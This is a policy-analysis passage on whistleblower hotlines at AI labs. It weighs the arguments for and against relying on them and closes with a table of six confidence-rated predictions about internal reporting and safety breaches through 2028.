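Supporters of hotlines have a good argument even if most of the evidence transfers badly to AI labs. A hotline is most valuable for exposing problems that would otherwise stay hidden. An auditor or a customer may discover a theft that no employee reports, but an unreported skipped test may stay hidden until the model does damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hotline exposes ten frauds and two skipped tests. If auditors would have found eight of the frauds within a year and nobody would have found the skipped tests, the hotline has contributed two discoveries of each kind, despite receiving five times as many reports of fraud.

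Lab staff may also have better evidence than most whistleblowers. A missing test log or a message telling someone to change a result is as concrete as the accounting entries Cynthia Cooper uncovered at WorldCom. An investigator with technical skills can check it the same day.

A hotline costs little compared with developing a model, and one true report about a dangerous model could justify decades of that expense. Large developers in California must already have an anonymous channel, so they only have to decide whether to pay for independent investigators and give them access to the board.

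### The strongest case against relying on one

A hotline passes on information, but a lab's worst decisions may not come from a lack of it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Suppose they have read every test result and decide to launch a model that a third of the safety team considers too dangerous. The team has no new information to give them, and if it goes to the board, the board will already have the risk report and the internal feedback on it.

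Wells Fargo's directors kept the sales goals despite years of figures on sales violations. A lab under pressure from competitors has at least as strong a reason to treat each complaint as an isolated mistake.

A hotline could also do harm by reassuring outsiders. A company can truthfully say it has an anonymous channel, a ban on retaliation and no reports of noncompliance. If 200 people knew the relevant facts, that record would look much the same whether or not anything was wrong. A regulator who relied on the record instead of inspecting the tests would make the public less safe.

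These two arguments concern different failures, and each seems right about its own. A hotline should help when someone below the top hides or overlooks a problem that the leaders would want to fix. It should help much less when the leaders know about the risk and accept it, unless independent directors can overrule them. In the second case, outside testers and regulators with a right to see the evidence are likely to do more good than another reporting channel. It is unclear which failure is more common at labs, because the companies publish neither their internal reports nor the outcomes of those reports.

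### Six predictions

The confidence levels below are judgments based on the evidence from other organisations. Each prediction runs to the end of 2028 unless the table gives another date.

| Prediction | Confidence | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Through 2027, at most one of the nine companies in the institute's index publishes yearly counts of internal reports with their outcomes | 80% | Two or more do so |
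| Fewer than a quarter of lab employees who raise a safety concern use a formal hotline to do it | 85% | A survey of all staff at a lab, with a high response rate, finds a quarter or more |
| AI safety makes up less than 10% of all hotline reports at any lab that publishes a full breakdown | 75% | A lab publishes a share of 10% or more |
| Through 2027, California wins no penalty in a case publicly known to have begun with a report through an SB 53 channel | 95% | The attorney general announces such a penalty |
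| The next independent investigation of a serious safety failure at a lab finds that an employee had warned a manager or executive beforehand | 75% | Investigators with access to staff and messages look for a warning and find none |
| The next serious breach of a safety framework to become public comes to light through a leak, an outside tester or the company's own monitoring, and not through a hotline | 85% | The company or an investigator credits a hotline report |

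The estimate for formal hotlines is based on Ethisphere's range of 11% to 18% for ordinary companies. It could be too low for labs if staff who distrust their managers turn to the anonymous channel, or too high if staff settle most safety concerns in ordinary technical discussion. The estimate for AI safety's share of reports is less certain because it is extrapolated from workplace safety and accounting, and because a single controversial launch could produce dozens of reports in a week.

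The prediction about earlier warnings is based on the corporate scandals, and it has the same problem with hindsight. A warning should therefore count only if it described the problem that later occurred and reached someone who could have acted.

The last prediction could come true even if hotlines work well, because a lab that fixes a problem after an internal report has little reason to announce it. We would learn more if the prediction proved false. If a lab credited a hotline with revealing a serious breach, that would be the first public evidence that these hotlines can do what safety advocates most want them to do.
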